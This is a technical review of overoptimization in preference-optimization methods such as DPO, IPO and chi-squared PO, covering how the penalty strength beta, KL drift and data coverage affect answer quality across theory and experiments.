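To see where training ends up, Rafailov and colleagues built a problem small enough to track every possible answer. The model makes three choices in a row, each among three options, as a language model picks one token after another, so there are 27 possible sequences. They trained a small recurrent neural network on three example sequences, as a stand-in for supervised fine-tuning, and then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC with a single comparison between two of those sequences. They chose a single comparison to exaggerate the scarcity of real preference data.

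All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability onto sequences outside the comparison, mostly onto a few of them. With IPO and SLiC, the probability of the compared sequences could fall sharply during training. DPO sometimes kept a good deal of probability on the preferred sequence, but its runs were noisy, and repeating the experiment at beta = 0.1 gave different distributions each time, as one would expect from a loss with many equally good solutions.

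Rafailov and colleagues ran the experiment with beta at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 and found similar trends at all three. In this problem, a fiftyfold increase in beta did not keep the model on the sequences it had data for. But a tiny network with one comparison is very different from a language model, and beta did matter in the large sweeps on real models covered in the next section.

### Small beta and the value of unseen tokens

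Rafailov and colleagues also have an argument for why a small beta should make the problem worse. It treats writing an answer as a sequence of decisions, one per token, and assigns a value to every unfinished answer. In the solution to the KL-penalized objective, this value is

V = beta × log Σ q(t) × e^(X(t)/beta).

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t. The reference model gives token t probability q(t), and X(t) is the reward for adding t plus the value of the longer unfinished answer that results. With a very large beta, V is the average of X(t) weighted by q(t). As beta shrinks, V approaches the maximum of X(t), even if the token that attains it is very unlikely under the reference model.

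Suppose ten next tokens are equally likely under the reference model. Nine of them lead to answers worth 0. The tenth never appears in the data, and the implicit reward wrongly assigns it a value of 1, so the average value is 0.1.

| Beta | Value of the unfinished answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 |

At a beta of 0.01, one mistaken estimate determines almost all of the value of the unfinished answer. That value then enters the X of the token before it, so the error spreads back to the start of the answer. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this bootstrapping from out-of-distribution actions, a well-known cause of failure when an agent learns only from recorded data.

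The argument is an interpretation of DPO, since DPO training never calculates V. Rafailov and colleagues did not measure the optimism directly, and the tree problem does not provide evidence of it, because its trends hardly changed with beta.

### An example where no beta works

Overoptimization could be unavoidable when the data give no information about most answers, or it could occur because DPO makes poor use of the data it has. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for the second explanation. They start from the principle of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, which is learning from a fixed set of recorded data. Under this principle, a learner should judge each option by the worst case consistent with the data, and so avoid options that the data cover poorly.

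Their example has one prompt and four answers, and a number n that sets both the size of the dataset and the rarity of two of the answers. With n = 10 it looks like this:

| Answer | Reference probability | Gold reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Useless | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The learner must choose between two reward functions, one of which is correct. They differ only in which of the two rare answers receives a reward of 1. The dataset holds ten comparisons between answers generated by the reference model. There is about a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears among these twenty answers, and both reward functions then fit the data equally well. In that case, Huang and colleagues assume that the learner picks the wrong one.

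The reference model's average gold reward is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.30. At beta = 0.5, DPO multiplies the reference probabilities by e^(r/0.5), where r is the fitted reward, which gives 1.36 for Safe, 0.05 for Good, 0.37 for Bad and 0.40 for Useless. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 62% for Safe and 17% for Bad, and the average gold reward rises slightly to 0.33. At beta = 0.1, the multiplier is e^5 for Safe and e^10 for Bad, so the model gives Bad 94% of the time and its average gold reward falls to 0.03.

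Always answering Safe would earn 0.5, and the dataset supports Safe well because half of its answers are Safe. Yet DPO earns at most about 0.34 at any beta. Safe and Bad are equally likely at beta = 1/(2 log n), which is 0.22 here. Below that, the wrong reward makes Bad more likely than Safe, and well above it, the model stays too close to the reference.

To rule out every beta at once, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, where one common answer is better than the rest by a small amount proportional to 1/log n. A beta above 1/(2 log n) is too large for the model to exploit that difference, so it gives the better answer at most two-thirds of the time. DPO therefore loses a fixed amount of reward at any n if beta is below that threshold, and an amount that shrinks only as 1/log n if beta is above it. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/log n.

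Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, like the ones in SLiC and in Jiang and colleagues' method, doesn't fix the problem in this example, because the term has the same value for both candidate models and can't help choose between them. Earlier proofs that such a term works assume that the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two functions in the set is also in the set. Neural networks don't satisfy that assumption.

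This is a worst case, built from two candidate rewards and an unlucky choice between them. Huang and colleagues prove that the failure happens with a probability of at least 6%, which rules out a general guarantee for DPO. Their proof does not establish how often real preference data resemble the example.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues trace the failure to the choice of divergence. KL grows only with the logarithm of p/q, the ratio of the model's probability for an answer to the reference model's. The chi-squared divergence is half the average of (p/q − 1)² over the reference model's answers. If a model moves all its probability to an answer that the reference model gives one time in a thousand, the KL is 6.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 500.

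The chi-squared divergence also bounds the average error of a learned reward on the trained model's answers. Let C be the average of p/q over those answers, which equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. If the reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's answers, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its average error on the trained model's answers is at most √C × ε. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence therefore helps keep this bound small. KL does not bound the error in this way.

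Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log(p/q) for each answer, χPO uses

p/q + log(p/q).

The loss is otherwise the same logistic loss, with beta multiplying the difference between the two answers and that difference clipped to a fixed range. The new first term comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm remains because a chi-squared penalty alone can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, where the reward can no longer be recovered from the optimal model.

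The change alters how far the optimal model can move. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL penalty allows an answer's probability to grow by a factor of up to about e^(R/beta). The mixed penalty allows a factor of about 1 + R/beta. For R = 1 and beta = 0.1, these are roughly 22,000 and 11. In the four-answer example, with the same wrong reward, the results are:

| Beta | DPO: probability of Bad | DPO: gold reward | χPO: probability of Bad | χPO: gold reward |
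|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

At beta = 0.5 the methods perform about equally well. χPO has an advantage at smaller values, where it can strongly favour Safe without giving all the probability to Bad. At beta = 0.05, χPO still overoptimizes and does worse than the reference model.

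The general guarantee compares the χPO model with any other model one might have wanted. Leaving out constants, the amount by which χPO falls short of that model is at most about

√(C/n) + beta × C + 1/(beta × n),

where C now measures how far the comparison model is from the reference and n is the number of comparisons. The middle term is bias, the price of staying too close to the reference, and it grows with beta. The last term is overoptimization and shrinks with beta. They balance at a beta of 1/√(C × n), and the whole bound then shrinks as 1/√n. From a thousand comparisons to a million, that is a factor of about 32. Only the C of the comparison model appears in the bound, so the data need to cover that model and not every model that training might reach. Safe has a C of 2 in the example, while Good has a C of 20, so the bound promises much more relative to Safe.

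The proof assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the data and that the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards. It also assumes that the network can represent the optimal model, that training finds the minimum of the loss, and that the implicit reward gaps stay within a known limit. The omitted constants include a factor of e^(2R), which is about 7 when R = 1 and about 22,000 when R = 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley-Terry model and say it also appears in all earlier work. The best beta also depends on C, which is not known in advance, and they say it is unclear how to choose beta from the data.

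Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, preferences need not follow any score. Raters may, for instance, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind in that setting. They give a pair of problems and show that every method does badly on at least one of them, however many comparisons it gets.

They tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia language model with 1 billion parameters and about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with those in the supervised fine-tuning data for 512 prompts. Each win rate in the table is the average of three runs, with its standard error.

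| Beta | Passes through the data | DPO win rate (%) | χPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

With a beta of 0.05 and one training pass, which Huang and colleagues consider a standard setup for DPO, DPO and χPO performed about the same. DPO got worse with more training and collapsed at the smaller beta, while χPO held up much better. χPO also had a far lower KL divergence from the reference model at the same beta. In practice, then, χPO was less sensitive to beta and training length, but it did not produce better summaries at the best setting.

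The comparison somewhat favors χPO. The same beta gives a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, and the table has no DPO run with a beta above 0.05, where performance might have held up with the extra training. Huang and colleagues also tuned two additional parameters for χPO. They describe the method as robust over a hundredfold range of beta, but the two values in the table differ only tenfold.

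The tested method also departs from the theory. For whole answers, p/q can be extremely large or small, which made training unstable. Huang and colleagues therefore capped the exponent and tried raising p/q to the power 1/4, which corresponds to a penalty between KL and chi-squared. They appear to have used this weaker version in most of the reported runs. They say the theory covers it too, but with slower improvement as the data grow.

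### How much drift a dataset can justify

A better penalty makes better use of the data, but the data also limit the gains. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues derived that, with a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, gains grow as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller.

Aouad and colleagues imagine a large pool of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. Each prompt makes a fraction f of the pool relevant. A procedure that departs by K nats from one that ignores rewards can gain at most s × √(2K). The data also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and any other answer has an expected reward equal to the average because the data contain no information about it. The best any procedure can do is to pick the best relevant answer among those compared, and the expected reward of that answer is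 at most s × √(2 log(1 + 2fM)) above the average. A scheme that compares every pair within a group of √(2M) answers and picks the winner comes within a factor of about √2 of these limits when K and the data are large.

They conclude that the KL budget should be about log(f × M). With 92,000 comparisons, the data term equals the KL term at about 12 nats if all of them are relevant to the prompt, and at about 5 nats if only one answer in a thousand is relevant. Kruzhilov's DPO runs reached about 250 nats over a 300-token answer. The calculated figures indicate a rough scale, not a threshold, because real networks generalize from the answers they have seen to similar ones, and the model reduces this generalization to the single number f.

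DPO has no KL budget to set, but the law can be converted into a value of beta. If the learned rewards of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the KL-penalized optimum has a KL of s²/(2 × beta²), so a budget of K nats corresponds to a beta of s/√(2K). With s = 1, every answer relevant and K = log(1 + 2M), beta is 0.26 for a thousand comparisons and 0.19 for a million. Having a thousand times more data would therefore be a reason to lower beta by only a little over a quarter.

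The experiments behind the law used explicit reward models. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and trained proxy reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of these answers. On 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers each, they applied either best-of-n sampling or an exponential reweighting of the answers, which approximates the KL-penalized optimum that DPO aims for. They recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy.

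For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish it from its square root. The fits of 97% to 99% also apply only to noise-free labels. When the gold model's labels followed Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed about a third of them, the fits fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M fit slightly better than its square root for the smallest proxy.

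Aouad and colleagues leave training a language model against their proxies to future work. Best-of-n with 8,192 answers also reaches a KL of only about 8 nats, well below what DPO models can reach. The experiments therefore support the slow growth with data, but not yet any particular KL budget or beta for DPO.

### Rewards that the model cannot express

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can also fail when the data cover every answer and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

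The derivation of DPO assumes a model that can give any probability to any answer. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer changes others. This limits the implicit rewards the network can express. The limit depends on beta, because the implicit reward is beta times the log-ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's. Suppose the log-ratios of two answers can differ by at most 5 nats. The network can then express a reward gap of up to 5 at beta = 1, but only up to 0.5 at beta = 0.1.

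Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO selects, from the rewards that the language model can express, the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones, with each pair of answers weighted by how often people compared it. If the model can express the gold reward, DPO finds it and returns the same model as RLHF. If it can't, which statisticians call misspecification, the result depends on which pairs are common in the data. Chen and colleagues found that DPO is not sensitive to sampling in this way when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, but this is guaranteed only for a language model that can represent any distribution.

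The paper's example has three answers with gold rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, for an average reward of 1. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can raise the probability of the first answer only by lowering that of the second, which is the best. If the data contain 50 comparisons between the first and third answers and only 5 for each of the other pairs, DPO mostly trains the model to rank the first answer above the third, which raises θ.

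| Comparisons per pair (1st–2nd, 2nd–3rd, 1st–3rd) | Method | θ | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | 1.03 |

With the lopsided data, both methods produce a model worse than the reference, although every label distribution is correct. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have improved on the reference. DPO fails at every beta, because its loss has its exact minimum at 0.40 when beta = 1 and at 0.40/beta in general, which is always on the wrong side of zero. A large beta limits the damage only by keeping the model close to the reference.

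For networks in general, the analysis covers only large values of beta, where the model stays near the reference and the set of expressible rewards is approximately flat. Multiplying a flat set that passes through zero by beta gives the same set, so under this approximation the expressible rewards don't depend on beta. The theory therefore gives little information about small values of beta, where the model drifts furthest from the reference.

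The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every answer in the data. The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the model can't express, and the network fits the rest. To stop the offsets from absorbing the whole reward, Gopalan and colleagues require them, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, to cancel out along every direction in which the network's parameters can move the model. They prove that, for a large enough beta, the result matches the RLHF optimum up to a small error. In the three-answer example, AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.50 and a gold reward of 1.20 with both sets of comparisons.

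They also fine-tuned three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, and the gap was widest when the training data came from a different source than the test. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on a general preference dataset raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO still clearly beat DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added parameters. This fits the idea that misspecification does more harm when the model is less flexible.

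The link between these gains and the theory is loose. Enforcing the condition on the offsets over the whole dataset takes too much computation for a large model, so Gopalan and colleagues apply it as a penalty within each small batch. With so few answers and billions of parameters, the condition will almost never hold exactly unless the offsets are zero, and the implementation deliberately keeps them away from zero. AuxDPO also reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the processors. The theory concerns large values of beta, but Gopalan and colleagues report no sweep of beta, so it is unclear from their tests whether the advantage grows or shrinks as beta falls.

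## Experiments that sweep beta and measure drift and quality

In theory, a model trained on imperfect preference data gets better at first and then worse as it drifts from its reference model. The theory doesn't give the point at which a real language model starts getting worse, so researchers train the same model several times with different values of beta, grade the answers, and measure the KL divergence from the reference model. They usually estimate the KL by sampling answers from the trained model and summing the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions over each answer.

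### The first sweep, on film reviews

Rafailov and colleagues ran a small sweep of beta in the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, an early, small language model, on film reviews. They gave it 25,000 review openings of two to eight tokens and sampled four continuations of each, which makes six pairs per opening. A sentiment classifier marked the more positive continuation in each pair as preferred. The same classifier supplied the gold reward, so they could plot it against KL without a human or AI judge.

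"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports a sentiment experiment that trained DPO with beta at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12. With some simpler baselines, the sweep had 22 runs, and each model was evaluated every 100 steps until training converged. DPO scored higher than PPO at every level of KL, even when PPO optimized the sentiment classifier's own score instead of a reward model learned from preference pairs.

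It is odd that PPO lost to DPO even when trained on the true reward. If the proxy and the gold reward are the same function, there is nothing to overoptimize, and the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective earns the most reward possible for its KL. PPO should have been unbeatable in this setting, but it did not get near the exact solution. The test shows that DPO was a better optimizer than two particular implementations of PPO on an easy task. Conditions also suited DPO, since the reference model had written all the answers and the labels contained no noise.

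The dialogue test in the same paper was closer to ordinary use, and its win rate fell slightly late in training. The test used only a beta of 0.1, so it can't show whether a higher beta would have prevented the decline.

### Seven values of beta and three model sizes

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues studied overoptimization using about 92,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They took three models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and first fine-tuned them on the same task with supervised learning. They then trained each model with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of beta, for a total of 63 combinations. Each run made one pass through the data, and they saved four evenly spaced intermediate checkpoints.

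For each saved model, they sampled summaries of 256 posts it had not trained on and measured the model's KL divergence from the reference model. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each summary with the dataset's summary of the same post. The two summaries appeared in random order because language-model judges tend to favour one position.

Rafailov and colleagues use KL terms that are easy to misread. They describe the runs that peaked early as having "wider KL budgets" in the main text and "a lower KL constraint" in a figure caption. Both phrases refer to a small beta, a weak penalty that leads to a high measured KL. Another caption uses "a low KL budget", apparently for the same runs.

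For all three methods, KL at the end of training clearly depended on beta. As beta fell and KL rose, the win rate climbed, levelled off and then dropped, the same hump-shaped curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reward models. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. At the same beta, IPO usually ended at a lower KL and lost less quality, and the largest model trained with IPO lost little or none.

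The same beta produces gradients of different strength in IPO and DPO. Comparing them at equal beta therefore does not by itself confirm Azar and colleagues' argument that IPO should resist overoptimization. In the form of the IPO loss used here, the gradient on a pair reaches zero when beta times the margin equals 1, where the DPO gradient still has 54% of its initial weight. SLiC's gradient also reaches zero there, yet SLiC behaved like DPO. IPO may have behaved differently because it is the only one of the three that pulls a margin back when training on other pairs has widened it too far.

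This explains a lower KL at a given beta, but it doesn't show that IPO produces better answers at a given KL, because its runs may have stopped nearer the peak of the same curve of quality against KL. Tang and colleagues reported in their earlier paper that the trade-off between KL and quality was broadly similar for all three losses. If so, much of IPO's advantage is that it is harder to overoptimize by accident, which is still useful to a developer who can do only a few runs.

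Model size mattered more than the choice of loss. At the same beta, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the two larger models, had low win rates, and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to decline.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a larger proxy reward model made the decline milder, but a larger language model did not. In DPO a single network serves as both, so a larger language model is also a larger implicit reward model. That would explain the benefit of size, although Rafailov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

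A second experiment used Gemma2-2b trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, with only DPO and SLiC. Across the values of beta, the win rate traded off against KL in the same way, so the hump is not specific to Pythia models or Reddit summaries.

### Decline within a single pass

Intermediate checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter models show that most runs with a small beta reached their best win rate after training on about a quarter of the data. After that, the KL kept rising and the win rate fell. The smaller models followed the same pattern, with KL rising almost without interruption.

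With 128 pairs in each batch, one pass through the data takes about 720 steps, and a quarter of it takes 180. The learning rate increased gradually over the first 150 steps, so these models were at their best roughly 30 steps after it reached its full value. The checkpoints are far apart, so the true peak could be somewhat before or after the quarter mark.

This happened because the model had moved far enough from the reference that the preference data no longer showed which further changes were improvements. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorizes examples it sees repeatedly, can't be the cause, because no run had seen any comparison twice.

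The best beta therefore depends on how long training lasts. A developer who evaluates the model only after a full pass over the data will prefer a larger beta than one who evaluates often and stops early. More passes make overoptimization worse, as the summarization runs by Huang and colleagues showed.

### How well Gao's law fits

Rafailov and colleagues next fitted Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning, which predicts the gold reward from d, the square root of the KL. They had no gold reward, so they used the GPT-4 win rate instead. The law fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but they add that a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

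The table gives the share of the peak gain that remains at each KL for the three curves, assuming they all start from zero gain and have the same peak.

| KL, as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Gao's law | Quadratic in d | Quadratic in KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% | 44% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 0% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% | −800% |

A quadratic in KL has to fall as steeply as it rises, while real curves rise quickly and fall slowly, so it is easy to fit the data better than it does. The quadratic in d is a stronger alternative to the reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues. When it starts from zero, it is the same as their law for best-of-n sampling. It differs sharply from the reinforcement learning law only well past the peak, where it predicts that the whole gain has gone and the reinforcement learning law predicts that more than half remains. The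 two fitted about equally well, so the data don't show which is correct.

The fit therefore supports a general shape, with a fast rise, a peak and a slower decline, but it does not show that direct methods follow the same law as reinforcement learning against a reward model.

Unlike rewards, win rates also can't exceed 100%. A model that hasn't drifted still wins some comparisons, whereas Gao's formula gives a reward of zero at zero drift.

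### How much noise there is

With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such win rates is about 4.4 points, so two runs need to differ by nearly 9 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Using the same prompts for both runs lowers this threshold somewhat. Rafailov and colleagues appear to have trained each combination of settings only once, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can also give different results.

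Noise also inflates peaks, because the best of several noisy scores is on average higher than the true quality of the model that achieved it. The scores after the peak then look like a decline. This could exaggerate the height of a hump, and in a single run it could produce a hump where true quality has none.

Noise is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern, because the same rise and fall in quality recurs across methods, model sizes and a second dataset, and some declines are far too large to be noise, such as DPO's collapse at the smaller beta in the runs by Huang and colleagues. The decline is well established, but the exact beta or KL at which it begins remains uncertain.

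The judge also adds uncertainty. In the 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues compared an older GPT-4 with human raters, using PPO summaries as the common opponent. DPO won 54% of the time according to GPT-4 and 58% according to people. The supervised fine-tuned model won 32% according to GPT-4 and 43% according to people, although the human figure rests on only 122 responses. If a judge underrates the supervised model, where DPO training starts, the improvement from there to peak quality will look larger than it would to people.

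### Direct and reward-model training at equal KL

Rafailov and colleagues describe the decline in quality in direct methods as similar to the one in RLHF. They did not train anything against a separate reward model, so they were comparing their results with curves that Gao and colleagues had measured on other models, using a different standard of quality. To find out which approach overoptimizes more, researchers have to run both on the same data and compare them at the same KL.

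*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the IPO loss both offline and online. The offline version trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs, as DPO normally does. The online version samples two new answers from the model being trained at each step, and a separate preference model picks the winner.

As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a gold model took the place of people. This one was an 11-billion-parameter T5, an older Google design. It relabelled four public datasets: the Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. The online version then trained a 770-million-parameter proxy preference model on the relabelled pairs, while the offline version trained on those pairs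 directly. Both versions used the same loss and got all their information about the gold model from the same labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of going through a separate model and fresh samples.

The offline version received more tuning. Tang and colleagues tried beta at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, three learning rates, and runs of 4,000 and 20,000 steps, and pooled the results. For the online version, they used one setting throughout, with a beta of 0.1 and 4,000 steps, which earlier work had tuned on the summarization task. Their beta corresponds to Azar and colleagues' tau, so the three values set target margins of 5, 1 and 0.5 nats. (One formula in the main text gives the target as beta/2, but the appendix, and the remark that a bigger beta regularizes more, both imply 1/(2 × beta).)

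Quality was the win rate over 2,048 prompts, with the gold model as judge. The opponent was a fixed model trained online on the gold model's verdicts. With that many prompts, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, a third of the standard error in the Pythia experiments.

On all four datasets, quality rose and then fell as KL increased in both versions. The online version was generally better at the same KL, and its peak was higher on every dataset. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the other two.

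When quality is plotted against drift from the reference model, direct methods and RLHF show curves of the same shape, but the curve for the direct method is lower. At the same drift, the direct method produced worse answers, and no beta in the sweep raised its quality to the peak of the online version. Choosing beta well moves a model to a better point on its own curve, but the evidence from IPO suggests that the curve is lower without a separate preference model and fresh samples.

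One reason for caution is that a small T5 proxy may share blind spots with a larger T5 gold model, which would make training against the proxy look safer than it would be with human judges. KL is also an imperfect basis for comparison, because it counts harmless changes of style as well as changes that matter. An offline model could score worse at equal KL because more of its drift consists of changes that don't improve quality. Finally, the online version needs more compute, since it must generate answers throughout training and needs a second network, and Tang and colleagues deliberately left compute out of the comparison.

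The film review test, where DPO beat PPO at every KL, held different things fixed, so it does not necessarily contradict this result. In that test, DPO and PPO differ in their loss, optimizer and source of answers, and a badly tuned PPO can lose for reasons unrelated to the reward. Tang and colleagues avoided PPO partly because there is no clear way to run it on fixed data. Their experiment is better evidence about the effect of a fixed dataset than about whether a given PPO system will beat a given DPO system.

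### Why fresh samples help

Tang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. One possible cause was the variety of answers, since the online version uses many more answers than the original dataset contains. To test this, they saved every answer pair and label from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset.

Training offline on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences, because both start from the same model and take the same steps. Shuffling the pairs first removed most of the online run's advantage, and the shuffled version came close to the online one only on the Chatbot Arena data. Slight shuffling, unlike heavy shuffling, did no harm.

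So the pairs have to come from something close to the current model when it trains on them, even if the data already contains the right answers. This agrees with the theory of poorly covered answers. When probability moves to an answer outside the original dataset, an online method soon samples that answer and gets it labeled, and if the answer is bad, the next training steps make it less likely.

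Tang and colleagues also built a dataset in which both answers in each pair came from a model with a very high win rate, taken from the end of online training. Offline training on these better answers produced a model only slightly better than the supervised fine-tuned model. In theory, the IPO optimum should beat the model that wrote the data. They suggest that this prediction fails because it assumes the data cover every possible answer.

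Taking at least one answer in each pair from the reference model did help. Datasets built this way clearly beat datasets in which both answers came from later models, even when the two answers differed a lot in quality. The original datasets were also hard to beat, and they were close to the reference model because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on both answers from every pair. These experiments support using data that match the reference model, as the derivation of DPO assumes.

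They also replaced IPO with a loss that raises the probability of the preferred answer without lowering that of the rejected one. Online training still did better than offline training on most datasets, and the two were about equal on Chatbot Arena. With this simpler loss, though, training on the shuffled pairs did about as well as training online. The order of the data therefore seems to matter most for losses that push two answers apart, as DPO, IPO and SLiC do.

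### Larger and newer models

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models of 3 and 11 billion parameters and the same small proxy. Larger models reached higher peaks. The 770-million- and 3-billion-parameter models peaked at similar KL values, although these aren't strictly comparable because each model has its own reference. The gap between ordinary offline training and online training shrank slowly as models grew, and the researchers could not tell whether it would eventually close.

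Both studies find that larger models achieve better peak results. Only in the Pythia sweep do larger models also seem to decline less from overoptimization, and its measurements are noisier. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to extend their sweep to larger models but lacked the computing power.

More recent sweeps use newer models, but they compare direct methods with each other rather than with training against a reward model. For instance, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) plots performance against KL for DPO on Anthropic's dialogues at beta values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. DPO is the baseline there for a method that adjusts beta.

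Kruzhilov's experiments from August 2026 are the most careful about random variation, with four or five seeds for most settings. They cover four models with 2.7 to 4 billion parameters, and training changed only a small set of added parameters in each. The sweep on Qwen3-4B with plain gradient descent also directly shows the crossing that the single-pair calculation predicts. The model with a beta of 0.01 had the higher KL for the first three passes, after which the model with a beta of 0.002 overtook it.

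In the same sweep, models that drifted further also fit the preference labels on held-out pairs better, and the best fit came at about the beta with the highest KL. This isn't evidence that they wrote better answers, since a model can learn to rank two answers correctly while writing worse ones. Kruzhilov graded generated answers for only a few settings, so the sweep can't show whether answer quality had already peaked.

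On the HelpSteer3 data, two runs with nearly the same training loss but different values of beta differed in KL by a factor of about ten, compared with the threefold gap described earlier.

The final model also depends on how beta changes during training. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) compares training runs that reached the same final beta by different paths. The resulting models differed measurably in how strongly they preferred correct to incorrect answers on a fixed set of questions. (The paper uses the opposite convention from the one here and treats a larger beta as stronger pressure to fit the preferences.) These differences matter once developers change beta during training, but a sweep that holds beta constant in each run cannot reveal them.

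## What the implicit reward can and cannot reveal

All the sweeps so far relied on an outside judge, such as GPT-4 or a gold reward model, to find where quality peaked. In RLHF, a developer can get some of this information without one. The reward model stays fixed while the language model trains, so the developer can plot the reward model's score against KL and use a few human judgements to find where the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. DPO's implicit reward, beta × log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)], can't replace the reward model's score in this plot, because the plot would look the same for a good model and a ruined one.

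### Every model is optimal for its own implicit reward

For any reward r, the KL-penalized optimum gives an answer the probability q × e^(r/beta) / Z. If r is the implicit reward of a model p, this becomes

q × e^(log(p/q)) / Z = p / Z,

and Z equals 1 because the probabilities in p already add up to 1. The optimum is therefore p itself.

The proof requires only that the reference model q gives some probability to every answer that p can give. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) uses the result to extend its analysis of reward hacking to DPO. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) uses it to justify a DPO-style score for programs that must pass several tests. The result is convenient in both papers, but it is a problem for diagnosis because even a model that writes only gibberish is the best possible model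 by its own implicit reward.

The average implicit reward of a model's own answers is beta × KL(p, q), by the definition of KL. A plot of this average against KL is a straight line with slope beta, both before and after quality peaks. Subtracting the KL penalty leaves zero at every point.

The implicit reward also changes with every training step, as Yamashita and colleagues point out, so the model is not learning to satisfy a fixed target. The scale of the implicit reward depends on beta, and it matches the reward behind the model only up to a constant for each prompt, which also depends on beta. The three-answer example from the theory of beta shows this effect, with the proxy reward of answer C always equal to 2.

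| Beta | Probability of C | Proxy reward of C | Implicit reward of C | Average implicit reward of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 2 | 1.14 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

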